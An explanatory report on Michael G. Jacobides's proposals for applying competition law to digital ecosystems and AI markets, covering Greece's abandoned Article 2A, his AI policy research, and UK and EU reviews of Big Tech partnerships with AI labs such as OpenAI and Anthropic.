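# Michael G. Jacobides on competition policy and AI market power

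## Why does Jacobides want competition law to look at ecosystems?

Michael G. Jacobides is a professor of strategy at London Business School who studies how firms gain power by reshaping the industries around them. Since about 2020 he has tried to apply this research to competition law, which restrains companies from acquiring or abusing market power. Competition authorities usually assess a company inside one market at a time. Jacobides argues that this misses much of what makes Apple, Google or Amazon powerful, and that authorities should also examine "ecosystems", the groups of firms and products organised around one leading company. He developed the argument about digital platforms and has since turned to AI, beginning with a 2021 study of the AI sector.

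Jacobides has taken part in policymaking as well as writing about it, often with Ioannis Lianos, a competition lawyer at University College London who was then head of Greece's Hellenic Competition Commission. *Regulating Platforms & Ecosystems*, a page on Jacobides's own website, gives the details. In February 2020 they organised a workshop with the World Economic Forum, which five heads of European competition authorities attended, along with antitrust judges and a Facebook executive. In April 2021 Jacobides submitted written testimony on competition in mobile apps to the US Senate's antitrust subcommittee. He sat unpaid on the committee that drafted Greece's new competition law and became the Greek commission's chief expert advisor on the digital economy. He also works with large technology firms through an advisory company, Evolution Ltd.

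Jacobides may no longer hold the Greek post. The web page is undated and still calls Lianos the commission's president, but Mary Sarp held that office by May 2026, according to Euro2day's *The new framework for "abuse of a dominant position" at a workshop* (2026). The page is therefore weak evidence that Jacobides still advises the commission or still works through Evolution.

Jacobides has advised companies in digital markets on strategy and competition policy, and has also advised competition authorities, according to the disclosure in a 2021 article he and Lianos wrote for ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy. The disclosure does not name the companies. Readers would want to know which ones he advised, because a rule that costs one platform money will often benefit its rivals or the firms that sell through it.

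### How authorities normally measure power

An authority that suspects a company of misusing its power generally begins by defining the relevant market, which is the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. The textbook method is to imagine that one firm sold every product in a candidate group and raised the price by 5 or 10 percent. If so many customers would switch to something outside the group that the increase would lose money, the group is too narrow, and the authority widens it and repeats the test. Once the increase would no longer lose money, the authority calculates each firm's share of sales within the group.

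A large, lasting market share, combined with obstacles that keep new rivals out, suggests that a firm is dominant, meaning it can act without much regard for competitors or customers. EU law allows dominance but forbids abusing it, for example by tying one product to another or refusing to supply rivals with something they cannot do without. In merger control, the authority uses similar analysis to judge whether a takeover would substantially weaken competition, and can block the deal or attach conditions. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does this work.

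Abuse cases are ex post, which means the authority acts after the conduct and has to prove the harm. This can take years. Ex ante rules bind named firms in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the European Commission proposed in December 2020, places a list of duties on large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". In the UK's more tailored version, the CMA designates a firm as having strategic market status and then writes conduct requirements for it.

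Jacobides's criticism of market definition starts with its reliance on substitution. A phone and the apps that run on it are complements rather than substitutes, since each makes the other more valuable. The usual method therefore puts them in separate markets and measures power in each one alone.

### Apple's two kinds of ecosystem

Jacobides and Lianos set out their alternative in Greece's note for a December 2020 OECD hearing, which the OECD published as *Competition Economics of Digital Ecosystems* (2020). They state that such firms now compete across the whole set of complementary products (the device, its operating system, the app marketplace, the apps and the network) rather than in the product market.

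Following a 2018 paper by Jacobides and others, the note defines an ecosystem as a group of firms whose complementarities are "unique or supermodular" and also non-generic. Two products are uniquely complementary when one is of little use without the other, and supermodular when more of one raises the value of the other. "Non-generic" means that a firm must shape its product for a particular partner. Electricity is a generic complement to a phone because the power company does nothing special for Apple. An iPhone app is non-generic because its developer writes it to Apple's specifications, and the developer becomes dependent on Apple because that work can't be moved elsewhere without further effort.

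Jacobides distinguishes two business meanings of "ecosystem". A multi-product ecosystem is one firm's family of linked products, such as Apple's phones, computers, cloud storage and television service, which are worth more to a customer who has several of them. A multi-actor ecosystem consists of separate firms whose products work together under rules that one of them, the orchestrator, largely sets. In the standard example, the iPhone app business, Apple is the orchestrator and the developers are complementors, firms whose products add value to the iPhone and need access to it.

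Each kind strengthens the other. *Externalities and complementarities in platforms and ecosystems* (Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer, 2024) argues that the multi-product bundle gives the orchestrator more bargaining power over its complementors as well as over the final customer. Apple and an app's developer both know that a customer with an Apple laptop, an Apple watch and years of photographs in Apple's cloud is unlikely to change phones because that one app becomes more expensive or disappears.

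This kind of power is concentrated at bottlenecks, the parts of an ecosystem that others need and few can supply. The Greek OECD note gives software interfaces, data-driven algorithms and contract terms as examples. These make the parts of the ecosystem work together, but they also let their owner charge other participants. The orchestrator can take a share of every sale of a complementary product, or study usage data to learn what each side is willing to pay.

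### What a market share leaves out

The ProMarket article uses this to criticize existing law. In 2021 Apple took a 30 percent commission from app developers and barred them from using their own payment systems inside apps. Apple's share of phone sales is a poor measure of how far it could push such terms, because developers are neither its competitors nor its customers in the phone market. Ecosystems that look like rivals may also share profits. Google was paying Apple billions of dollars a year for search traffic while the two competed in mobile operating systems.

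Jacobides and Lianos imagine a world economy of just three firms, Apple, Google and Amazon, each selling the full range of goods. Every product would have three competing sellers, and they write that traditional metrics would show no problem.

The thought experiment somewhat overstates the case. Merger authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Three equal sellers score about 3,333, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. EU law also recognises collective dominance, where a few firms together hold the power that one might hold alone. But these tools apply when firms merge or act in step. The thought experiment is right that they don't deal easily with a single firm that holds a third of every market and squeezes the suppliers and app makers who have built their businesses around it.

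A sceptic could reply that courts have dealt with lock-in before. In the 1992 Kodak case, the US Supreme Court accepted that parts and servicing for one manufacturer's machines could form their own market, even though the machines faced competition. Jacobides and Lianos cite this case, and later ones on operating systems and payment cards, as proof that competition law widens its concepts when business changes. Kodak could equally be proof that market definition is more flexible than they allow. But an aftermarket case does not explain how the orchestrator's rules, sources of revenue and other products combine, and Jacobides and Lianos want authorities to study that combination.

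The economist Kerber (2023), in *Dynamic Competition, Digital Ecosystems, and Competition Policy*, points out that an orchestrator may need power over the other firms in its ecosystem, including the power to monitor them, to run the ecosystem at all. But it can also use that power to exploit them or extend its reach into neighbouring markets. A legal test has to tell these uses apart, and measuring how much power a firm has is not enough to do that.

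### Ecosystem failure, and three ways to regulate it

Economists justify intervention in markets by pointing to market failures, such as pollution that nobody pays for. Jacobides wants a similar concept, "ecosystem failure", for harm caused by how an ecosystem is structured and governed. Customers or complementors may be harmed, and the harm may be innovation that never happens because the orchestrator decides who can innovate. In 2021, he and Lianos wrote in ProMarket that no theory of ecosystem failure yet existed and that one was needed.

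They compared three responses, at greater length in Jacobides and Lianos (2021), in *Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice*.

One option is to stretch existing law. They regard this as the natural first step, but expect it to fail for the reasons above. Without a new theory, an authority that tries to analyse an ecosystem ends up defining a market and counting shares. The term "ecosystem" was already common by then. Lianos (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition*, later counted 105 uses of it in the European Commission's 2019 expert report on digital competition and 98 in the US House of Representatives' report of 2020, though only 15 in the UK's Furman review. Word counts are a crude measure, but these fit their complaint that the term had spread before there was a method for applying it.

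Legislators can also set ex ante rules, such as the DMA, that ban certain firms from a list of harmful practices. Jacobides and Lianos object that it is hard to say what is wrong with a practice without knowing how the ecosystem is built and how its orchestrator makes money. They also have doubts about the DMA's test for gatekeepers.

They favour combining some rules fixed in advance with a broader power to pursue abuses afterwards. One model was Germany, where the competition authority had already acted against Facebook and an amendment to the law let it move against digital conglomerates whose ecosystems span several markets. The other was Article 2A of the Greek competition act, which the two men had helped to draft.

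### What Article 2A would have required

The Greek government published the clause for consultation in August 2021. It prohibited the abuse of power in an ecosystem "of structural importance for competition". *Special competition rules on digital ecosystems* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, sets out the draft's definitions and tests. Together with the drafters' description in ProMarket, it shows what the Greek commission would have had to establish. Lianos named Booking.com as a company the clause might reach.

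The commission would first identify an ecosystem. The draft defined one as a network of interlinked and largely interdependent activities that different firms aim at the same group of users, or as a platform that connects such activities. Hotels and a booking site that serve the same travellers seem to qualify. One company's range of products would not meet the network definition, which requires different firms.

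Next comes structural importance, which takes the place of dominance in a market. The commission would look at several things:

- the ecosystem's economic strength, market share or revenue relative to one or more sectors of the Greek economy
- its hold on important resources, such as competitively sensitive data or businesses that depend on it to reach customers
- how far other firms need it to reach Greek supply and sales markets
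- its business model as a whole

For Booking.com, the question would be how much of the Greek hotel trade depends on the site, regardless of its share of a carefully defined market for online reservations.

The commission would then have to count the independent ecosystems available to users. If there were at least four, each a viable alternative, the clause did not apply. DLA Piper noted that this gave firms some legal certainty, but that the government never explained in its impact assessment why it chose four, and that the number might look arbitrary. The threshold does fit the thought experiment, since an economy of three all-purpose firms would not qualify for the exemption.

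The authority examines conduct only at this stage. According to Jacobides and Lianos, it must identify the practices at fault, show that they amount to an abuse, and explain the ecosystem failure they produce in terms of the ecosystem's architecture and business model. It must also weigh any well-supported justification the company offers. For instance, a booking site might defend a restriction on hotels' own prices by arguing that it stops travellers from searching on the site and then booking elsewhere.

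This test was demanding and largely ex post. ProMarket presents Article 2A as a combined approach, but DLA Piper noted that the draft listed no advance prohibitions and stayed close in spirit to the EU's ordinary ban on abuse of dominance. It would have been a combined approach only in the sense that it applied alongside the DMA. Article 2A was new mainly in where it had the authority look for power.

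### Why it never became law

The Greek parliament passed the reform in January 2022 without the clause. The Hellenic Parliament's text of the law adds a new Article 1A, on invitations to form a cartel and announcements of future prices between competitors, and then moves directly to merger control. *Competition law trends 2022* (2022), a review of the year by the Greek law firm Zepos & Yannopoulos, notes that some proposed changes were not adopted, and describes a settlement procedure that covers only infringements of Articles 1, 1A and 2.

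The reason for the deletion is harder to establish. Before the vote, Business Daily's *The crucial battle over supervision of ecosystems* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Ministry of Development had deleted the provision, but it gave no reason. Lianos's public defence of the clause indicates that critics had argued it would encroach on other regulators, above all the telecoms authority. He answered that the consultation text left that authority's powers intact, that the clause had been in the draft since August 2020, and that affected firms had discussed it at length. Greece's tourism confederation supported the clause. Tourism accounts for about a quarter of Greek GDP, and Lianos's case relied heavily on platforms such as Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia, which might matter a great deal to Greece without being dominant in any one market or large enough for the DMA to cover.

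The idea does not seem to have returned. Only three provisions of a bill before the Greek parliament in July 2026 affected the commission, and all three concerned its existing powers, according to Euro2day's *Competition Commission*. So there is no case law on the tool that Jacobides helped to design. Nobody knows whether an authority could have met its requirements, or how a court would have interpreted "structural importance".

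### Is it too early to legislate?

The best-known call for caution came from Frédéric Jenny, a French economist in the same circle. He chaired the December 2020 hearing for which the Greek note was written (OECD, *Summary of discussion of the hearing on Competition Economics of Digital Ecosystems*). His 2021 paper, *Competition Law and Digital Ecosystems: Learning to Walk Before We Run*, appeared in *Industrial and Corporate Change*, which Jacobides co-edits and which also published his paper with Lianos. Jenny, Jacobides and Lianos spoke at the same Greek commission event that October.

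Jenny accepts most of the diagnosis. His paper draws on business research as well as economics, discusses how hard it is to apply traditional analysis to digital firms, and treats competition within ecosystems and competition between them as separate problems. It ends with a research agenda for economists and competition authorities. In a companion article in *Changing the way we think*, Jenny (2021) calls many of the traditional tools inadequate or hard to use for competition between ecosystems. He adds that authorities need further economic thinking and an understanding of ecosystems' business models before they can make informed decisions.

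The disagreement is about whether the law or the theory should come first, and some of the evidence against Jacobides and Lianos comes from their own OECD note. It left open where an ecosystem's boundaries lie, how to assess competition between ecosystems, what metrics would show dominance inside one, and whether the dominant firm is always the orchestrator. These are close to the elements of an Article 2A case. An authority using the clause would have had to explain an ecosystem failure to a court when the clause's own drafters said there was no theory of such failures.

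They answer that waiting is also risky. Ecosystems tend to tip, because one that pulls ahead attracts still more users and developers, and an authority that waits for a finished theory may find no competition left to protect. They ask regulators to compare the effects of acting with those of not acting. Much then depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A wrong decision in a single case can be appealed, which favours a case-by-case tool like Article 2A over a fixed list of prohibitions. But the possibility of appeal doesn't help a judge decide where an ecosystem ends, and on that point Jenny had the stronger argument in 2021.

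### The theory since 2021

Jacobides and colleagues have since laid some of the missing groundwork, starting with the benefits of platforms and ecosystems. Platforms solve matching failures, where buyers and sellers of varying quality cannot find each other, and can also give outside innovators a common base to build on. Ecosystems solve cooperation failures, where separate firms could create something valuable together but do not share knowledge, agree on standards or coordinate their work. These arrangements then create new problems internally. A functional failure occurs when the members no longer deliver joint value to the customer. A distributional failure occurs when participants cannot capture value in proportion to what they contribute, either because some members game the system or because the orchestrator abuses its position.

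The link between the two failures is the most useful part for competition law. If an orchestrator takes too much, complementors invest less or leave, the product gets worse, and customers suffer too. An unfair split between businesses then becomes the kind of harm that competition authorities already recognise. An authority could check whether developers spent less or left, or whether quality fell, after a change in terms.

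The theory is still some way from being a legal test. The article is conceptual, with no measurements, and cites other scholars who doubt that "ecosystem" is yet defined tightly enough for robust measurement. "In proportion to contribution" is also a difficult standard to apply, because complements are worth little alone. An app store without apps would earn close to nothing, as would apps without a store, and the article gives no formula for dividing what they earn together. Members can abuse the system too, so some restrictions that look like exploitation will be the orchestrator's defence against free riders, which is Kerber's difficulty again.

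Lianos has taken the idea further into law. In January 2026 Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt, in *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, criticised two habits of argument. "Natural order rhetoric" treats the orchestrator's private rules as given and superior to regulation, when those rules are often a deliberate strategy for collecting profits. "Power rhetoric" corrects this but can leave out the fact that ecosystems need private rules to function. They propose comparing what private and public governance would each achieve in a given setting, including effects on society well beyond prices and innovation.

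That is more balanced than a plain case for intervention, and harder for regulators, who would have to weigh public values that competition authorities have seldom had to rank. Their definition also covers only half of Jacobides's scheme. It requires a community of independent actors, so it describes Apple's dealings with app developers well, but not the lock-in Apple creates with its own phones, watches and cloud storage.

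## What has Jacobides recommended on AI?

Jacobides has published three main pieces on AI policy: a 2021 study of the AI sector, a 2024 survey of British company directors and a 2025 article on the politics of AI regulation. His recommendations are mostly about which problems governments should work on and who in government should be responsible for them. He seems to have proposed nothing for AI as specific as Greece's Article 2A.

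### The AI sector before ChatGPT

In *The evolutionary dynamics of the artificial intelligence ecosystem*, Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon (2021) asked who makes, uses and profits from AI. They drew on a large survey, 37 interviews with senior executives and 30 projects at the Boston Consulting Group, where Candelon worked. They wrote more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so they covered machine learning in general, including search, product recommendations and image recognition.

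They divide the sector into three activities. Enablement means supplying what AI runs on, such as chips, data centres and data-processing software. Production means building and training models, often with libraries of ready-made code such as Google's TensorFlow. Consumption means using a model in a particular business. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent did all three. Most other firms did only part of the work and relied on one of these giants for the rest. For example, a start-up might adapt a giant's general tools for banks, while a traditional company with few AI skills might buy a finished product.

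Unlike a steam engine, a machine-learning system can also improve through use, since each use may produce data for further training. The firms with the most users therefore gain the most from this feedback. They also learn from other companies' users. Google and Facebook, for example, received real-time information on behaviour from outside software that connected to theirs. In the terms of Jacobides's wider theory, the companies behind that software were complementors strengthening the orchestrators they depended on.

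Computing power was the other great advantage. Hyperscalers, the few companies that rent it out on a very large scale, were spending between $1 billion and $3 billion on a single data centre. Jacobides and colleagues quote an estimate that training a single language model might have cost $10 million, more than most start-ups could afford. They thought that a few firms might soon train all the large models and leave everyone else to adapt them. They describe processing power as a bottleneck controlled by Big Tech, which helps to explain why these companies gave software away. Google let academics use TensorFlow for free, the academics helped to improve it, and the spread of AI brought the hyperscalers more customers for computing power.

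Large firms also renewed themselves by buying smaller ones, as Google did with the AI laboratory DeepMind, and by hiring academics. Between 2014 and 2018, Google and DeepMind hired 23 tenured or tenure-track academics. The authors argued that high profits let such firms buy companies that might have become rivals. They had no systematic evidence for this, and in a footnote they called for a study of AI acquisitions. They also did not think the sector was closed to newcomers. Snowflake, a data-management company, had overtaken Amazon in one product area.

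### Whom should governments support?

Jacobides and colleagues argue that AI did not suffer from the underinvestment that economists often use to justify subsidies for a "general-purpose technology" such as electricity. In that argument, private investors spend too little because the technology's benefits spread too widely for them to collect. With AI, Big Tech had already paid for much of the research, because it used AI in its own products and sold the computing power that other users needed. If the state had a reason to step in, they write, it was "to stop too much power shifting from states to firms".

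They wanted governments that promised to "support AI" to say whether they meant Big Tech, specialist developers, alternatives to Big Tech's code libraries, or ordinary firms that use AI. The choice matters because the gains from AI were uneven. They cite a 2020 study of listed American companies by Tania Babina and colleagues, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI workers was associated with 17.3 percent higher sales among the largest third of firms, 4.3 percent in the middle third and no gain in the smallest. A subsidy open to every firm would probably have helped the largest firms most.

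The argument is weaker for public research. Big Tech paid for AI it could use itself, while university researchers still lacked computing power and data. The article cites two Stanford academics, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who wanted a national cloud service for researchers. That would be a subsidy, but it would also make universities less dependent on the hyperscalers. The article's reasoning seems to favour such a scheme, though it does not endorse one.

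They also say little about how a state should limit corporate power, beyond suggesting that competition law may need to take more account of ecosystems. Their main contribution is to argue that the giants' position was not inevitable. In 1998 Google's founders warned that advertising gave search engines mixed incentives, and called for a transparent search engine "in the academic realm". They later chose advertising, and loose rules on personal data made that choice very profitable, which suggests that different rules could change how the giants develop.

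### What still holds in 2026

The account of computing power has held up well. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* describes computing power as a "strategic moat" whose owners can influence which models compete and which start-ups grow. Jacobides has continued to make a related point about profits, saying in a masterclass with the *Financial Times* that the people making money from AI were for now "those selling the shovels and the spades". According to London Business School's *How disruptive will AI really be?*, he meant Nvidia, which sells chips, and cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

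The expectation that a few firms would train large models for everyone else has also largely come true. These models are now called foundation models because developers can adapt one model to many uses. Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models, which their developers do not release for others to run, had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. Those figures combine all closed models, so they do not show any one company's share.

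But the leading firms have changed since the 2021 article, whose "AI giants" include no specialist model makers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI became a leading firm without a search engine or social network to supply it with data, which suggests that the feedback loop mattered less for building language models than for search or advertising. It did need Microsoft's computing power, as one would expect from the bottleneck argument. Microsoft invested in OpenAI rather than buying it, and an account of growth by acquisition explains little about such deals.

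### A survey of company directors

By 2024 Jacobides had turned from the companies that make AI to the industries that use it. Jacobides and Ma worked with the Institute of Directors, a British business association with about 20,000 members, on *Assessing the expected impact of generative AI on the UK competitive landscape* (2024). Ma was a doctoral student at London Business School. The state research funder UK Research and Innovation paid part of the cost, and Jacobides's own firm, Evolution Ltd, supported the work.

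The team held workshops to develop hypotheses, then sent a questionnaire to the institute's members and a small comparison group of the business school's alumni and executive students, and received 277 responses. The team used later workshops to ask why certain answers went together. Altogether, 101 people took part in 15 workshops, three of which were with a private equity firm.

Jacobides and Ma's best-known result concerns proprietary data, meaning data that a company has and its rivals lack. Respondents who considered such data important to their success were 63 percent more likely to believe that generative AI could make firms significantly more distinctive. A plausible reason is that if every firm can rent the same model, a firm needs something else to stand out. When they added technical expertise and experience-based know-how to the analysis, only proprietary data still predicted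 this belief.

The 63 percent may exaggerate the difference. For a similar result on pattern recognition, the authors' chart presents odds ratios of about 1.7 as though they meant "times as likely". The 63 percent may also be an odds ratio. In that case, if half of one group expects AI to make firms distinctive, an odds ratio of 1.63 would put the other group at 62 percent, which is only about a quarter more.

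A larger problem is that the survey recorded directors' expectations, because nobody yet had good data on AI's effect on competition. The directors also chose to take part in a time-consuming study, and the authors acknowledge that they may have heard mainly from firms at the forefront of the technology, or from optimists. Even if the questionnaire reached only the institute's members, fewer than 2 percent of them replied.

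The step from this result to competition policy is even less secure. Jacobides and Ma argue that large firms have a disproportionate share of proprietary data and will therefore benefit more from AI. But they asked how important proprietary data was to a firm's success, not how much the firm had, and let respondents decide what counted as proprietary. The link between firm size and proprietary data is a reasonable hypothesis, and their interviews support it, but the survey did not measure it.

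The findings on profits are also hard to reconcile. Directors who expected the most change in their industry tended to expect its total value to grow. Yet enthusiasm for AI was not statistically linked to expecting larger profits across the industry, and the authors conclude that enthusiastic firms hoped for "a bigger slice" of existing profits. If those firms are right, AI could increase concentration in industries outside technology.

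### What they asked the government to do

Jacobides and Ma want policymakers to consider ways of sharing proprietary data, while protecting privacy, in industries where a few firms hold most of it. They add that policy may need to focus less on AI itself and more on who owns and uses the underlying data. They do not specify which data firms should share, with whom or at what price. Depending on those details, a sharing rule could help small rivals or merely discourage everyone from collecting data.

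Some of the paper's advice to businesses works against its policy recommendations. It recommends that companies build up proprietary data, use it to create a "moat" and make full use of any protection that regulation gives them. This may be good advice for a company, but one that has just spent heavily on its own data will have a strong reason to lobby against sharing it.

For industries where AI could widen the gap between strong and weak firms, the authors suggest subsidies for adopting AI, tax incentives for research and particular help for small and medium-sized companies. This is more generous than Jacobides's position in 2021. The two positions are compatible if the money goes to firms that would otherwise fall behind. But subsidised firms would mostly rent their models and computing power, so by the 2021 article's reasoning, some of the money would go to the hyperscalers. The 2024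 recommendations contain no safeguard against this.

Jacobides and Ma want guidance tailored to each sector, partly because existing regulation affects who is exposed to AI. In the workshops, people from regulated professions worried much less about new competitors than people from unregulated ones such as strategy consulting. In London Business School's *Is generative AI worth the hype?*, Jacobides joked that AI should in theory have "obliterated" lawyers, but they are protected by rules they designed themselves. Sector rules can preserve public trust but also let established firms charge too much, and Jacobides and Ma ask policymakers to watch for both effects.

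They offer a map of industries to help officials decide where to look. In information and communication, ambitions for AI are high and barriers to using it are low. In health, education, construction and financial services, ambitions are also high, but so are the barriers. The map could help a government decide where to remove obstacles. They also want officials to use it to spot growing monopolies, but it lacks the most important information for that, since neither axis measures concentration.

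### The CMA's blind spot and an AI Authority

In the spring of 2024, 13 British regulators published their approaches to AI. Jacobides and Ma complain that each approached AI in terms of its existing responsibilities. For example, the communications regulator Ofcom concentrated on harmful content and fraud, and the Information Commissioner's Office on data protection. In *Assessing the expected impact of generative AI on the UK competitive landscape*, London Business School's press release for the paper, Jacobides warned of "a risk of regulators overlooking generative AI within their responsibilities".

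Jacobides and Ma treat the CMA as the regulator whose concerns are closest to theirs. It had examined whether a few makers of foundation models could come to dominate, and how this might affect neighbouring businesses such as cloud computing, search and office software. But it had not explicitly asked how AI might change competition in other industries. An authority could keep the market for models competitive and still miss AI's effect on competition among law firms or insurers, where the companies with the best data might pull ahead of their competitors. They suggest that the CMA may need to broaden its work to cover these effects.

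The criticism fairly describes the gap, but it is less clear what the CMA could have done about it in 2024. The CMA could already study almost any UK market without new powers, but it needed evidence. Jacobides and Ma had themselves relied on directors' expectations because hard data did not exist.

They also warn that Big Tech might use AI to expand into more industries. Jacobides was more sceptical in 2021. He and his co-authors pointed out that Babina's study had found no link between investing in AI and moving into new industries, and that Facebook's dating service and Uber's self-driving cars had both disappointed. They suspected that customer data and relationships explained Big Tech's expansion better than AI did. The 2024 survey included a question on whether suppliers might bypass a firm and deal directly with its clients, but those suppliers need not be AI companies. So there is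 little evidence for the warning about Big Tech.

Jacobides and Ma's most concrete institutional proposal is a single body to take charge of these questions. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who wrote one of the paper's two forewords, had introduced a private bill to create an AI Authority that would coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Jacobides and Ma call the bill "a move in the right direction" but want the authority to have a wider remit that includes education, employment and competition, and enough money to attract experts. They leave open whether it could give the CMA instructions or order companies to share data. An authority with those powers could duplicate or override the CMA, which already has its own legal tests and appeals, though it might do little more than coordinate without them.

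The paper came out just before the government called a general election, and the bill fell when Parliament dissolved. Holmes introduced a new version in 2025. The authors wrote that their analysis "does not provide answers, but rather raises questions".

### Has his position changed since 2024?

Jacobides's fullest recent statement on AI is *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation* (2025), written with Gawer and other colleagues. They argue that domestic politics and international rivalry shape AI rules. They want regulation that helps AI revive economies while limiting corporate concentration and keeping markets open to challenge.

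Evolution Ltd's *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation* (2025), a summary of the same work, distinguishes a few "supplier states", which seek global influence by producing generative AI, from the majority of countries, "adopter states" that mainly use it. It argues that this division and Big Tech lobbying fragment the rules and make markets harder to contest. Regulation, it adds, can fail by drifting, by leaving lawsuits to settle the rules, or by allowing companies to lock customers into their ecosystems.

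They recommend separate oversight of models, their deployment and the wider system, with expertise on each sector built in. For a medical tool based on a foundation model, this would presumably mean separate checks on the model, the hospital's use of it and its effects across health care. They also want governments to treat regulation as a way to design markets as well as reduce risk.

Jacobides has remained concerned about corporate power since 2021, but his emphasis on how to organise oversight has changed. In 2024 he wanted one body with clear responsibility, while in 2025 he favoured several layers with sector expertise in each. He may not have abandoned the earlier idea, since an AI Authority could coordinate those layers. He does not seem to have published a submission on AI to the CMA or the European Commission in 2025 or 2026, or a detailed plan for European AI policy.

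Most of his other recent work is advice for managers. *Why Gen AI May Be Missing the Real Target* (Jacobides, 2025) argues that a firm's exposure to AI depends more on how it creates value for customers than on which tasks AI can do. London Business School's research video *How disruptive will generative AI be?* (December 2025) is about when AI replaces activities and when it changes competitive advantage.

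A January 2026 article for the European start-up publication *Sifted* comes closer to competition policy. According to Evolution Ltd's summary, AI companies have been running an enormous free trial that cannot last, and investors will force them to charge more. His framework suggests a further worry, that prices may rise after customers have built their work around one provider and can no longer leave easily, which would be lock-in of the kind he describes at Apple. The summary presents the problem as who pays and how much, and does not call for a remedy.

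Evolution Ltd's follow-up to the 2024 survey, *What Are Generative AI's Competitive Implications?*, may matter more for his recommendations. It covers 531 UK directors studied between 2024 and 2026. Their expectations differed markedly even within the same narrow part of an industry, depending on how they saw their firm's value to customers. Sector-by-sector policy may therefore be too coarse, because two similar firms could need different help. The directors' expectations also stayed stable while AI changed quickly. The researchers attribute this to settled ways of thinking about the business, which gives regulators a reason to look for evidence of AI's actual effects on prices, entry and market shares.

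## Can competition law reach the partnerships between AI labs and Big Tech?

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2024 without buying the company, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Anthropic. The labs get money and computing power from these partnerships, while the large cloud companies get a stake in firms that might otherwise have challenged them. Authorities would normally examine the purchase of a rival under merger control, but that applies only if one company gains control of another, or at least influence over it. The UK's CMA found that it had jurisdiction over only one of the five AI deals it reviewed.

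### What each side gives and receives

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a typical deal. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, in return for notes convertible into non-voting shares. Anthropic made Amazon its primary cloud provider for certain workloads and agreed to use Amazon's own chips. It also agreed to offer its models on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers rent models. Amazon gained a right to be consulted on significant business issues.

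Some of the investment can therefore return to the investor as payment for computing power. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop 2026), OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising.

Other deals vary in size and form. Google holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, has lent it money that can convert into more, and supplies it with computing power. Microsoft's deal with the French lab Mistral was far smaller, at €15 million in bonds that would convert into less than 1 percent of the company. Microsoft also licensed the technology of Inflection, an American chatbot developer, and hired almost its entire team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, without buying the company.

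### When is a partnership a merger?

The CMA can block or change a deal only if it establishes a "relevant merger situation". This means that two businesses have "ceased to be distinct" and are large enough in the UK. The CMA can refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation only within four months of its completion or of the material facts becoming known, whichever is later.

Businesses can cease to be distinct without a full takeover. The lowest level of control is material influence, the ability to sway a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. Moving from one level to the next can count as a new merger, but gaining more influence within the same level does not.

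A contract for computing power can give the supplier material influence over an AI lab, even without voting rights. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA explained that this may happen when a lab depends so heavily on a supplier that the supplier can influence its commercial policy. Exclusivity or limits on how the lab sells its technology could create such dependence. But Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere, offered its models through Amazon and others, and did not need Microsoft's consent for its plans.

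The size tests can also rule out a case. At the time of the Amazon review, the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. Anthropic's turnover was too low, and the CMA tried several descriptions of the companies' products without finding one that reached 25 percent. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

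### The CMA's five reviews

Secondary accounts differ on whether the CMA found it had jurisdiction in the Inflection case. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) records a clearance, which it gives only when it has jurisdiction. The table follows the CMA's decisions and case pages, including *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

| Deal | Decision | Did the CMA find jurisdiction? | Outcome |
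|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No: no material influence | Case closed |
| Microsoft/Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Cleared after initial review |
| Amazon/Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No: size tests not met | Case closed |
| Alphabet/Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No: no material influence | Case closed |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No: material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Case closed |

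The CMA interpreted the test broadly in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. It decided that a team and its know-how might count as a business even without other assets. It also counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, which brought Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of UK chatbot visits above 25 percent. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had very few users and competitors could easily copy its features.

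The Google case showed that regulators may not know about the rights they need to assess. Google's rights to be consulted by Anthropic were in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry, according to *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. It eventually found no material influence.

### The European Commission and changes to the law

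EU merger law sets a higher bar than the UK's because material influence is not enough. It requires a lasting change of control, meaning that one company gains "decisive influence" over another. Fortune (2024) reported that the European Commission began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024 and soon added Mistral to a wider review of generative AI deals. By May, it reported that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation of the OpenAI deal because it fell short of a takeover. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed in June that Microsoft had not gained lasting control, but said the Commission was asking for more information about the partnership's exclusivity clauses.

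The Commission regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but the deal was too small for automatic EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case. They withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Illumina case in September 2024 that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

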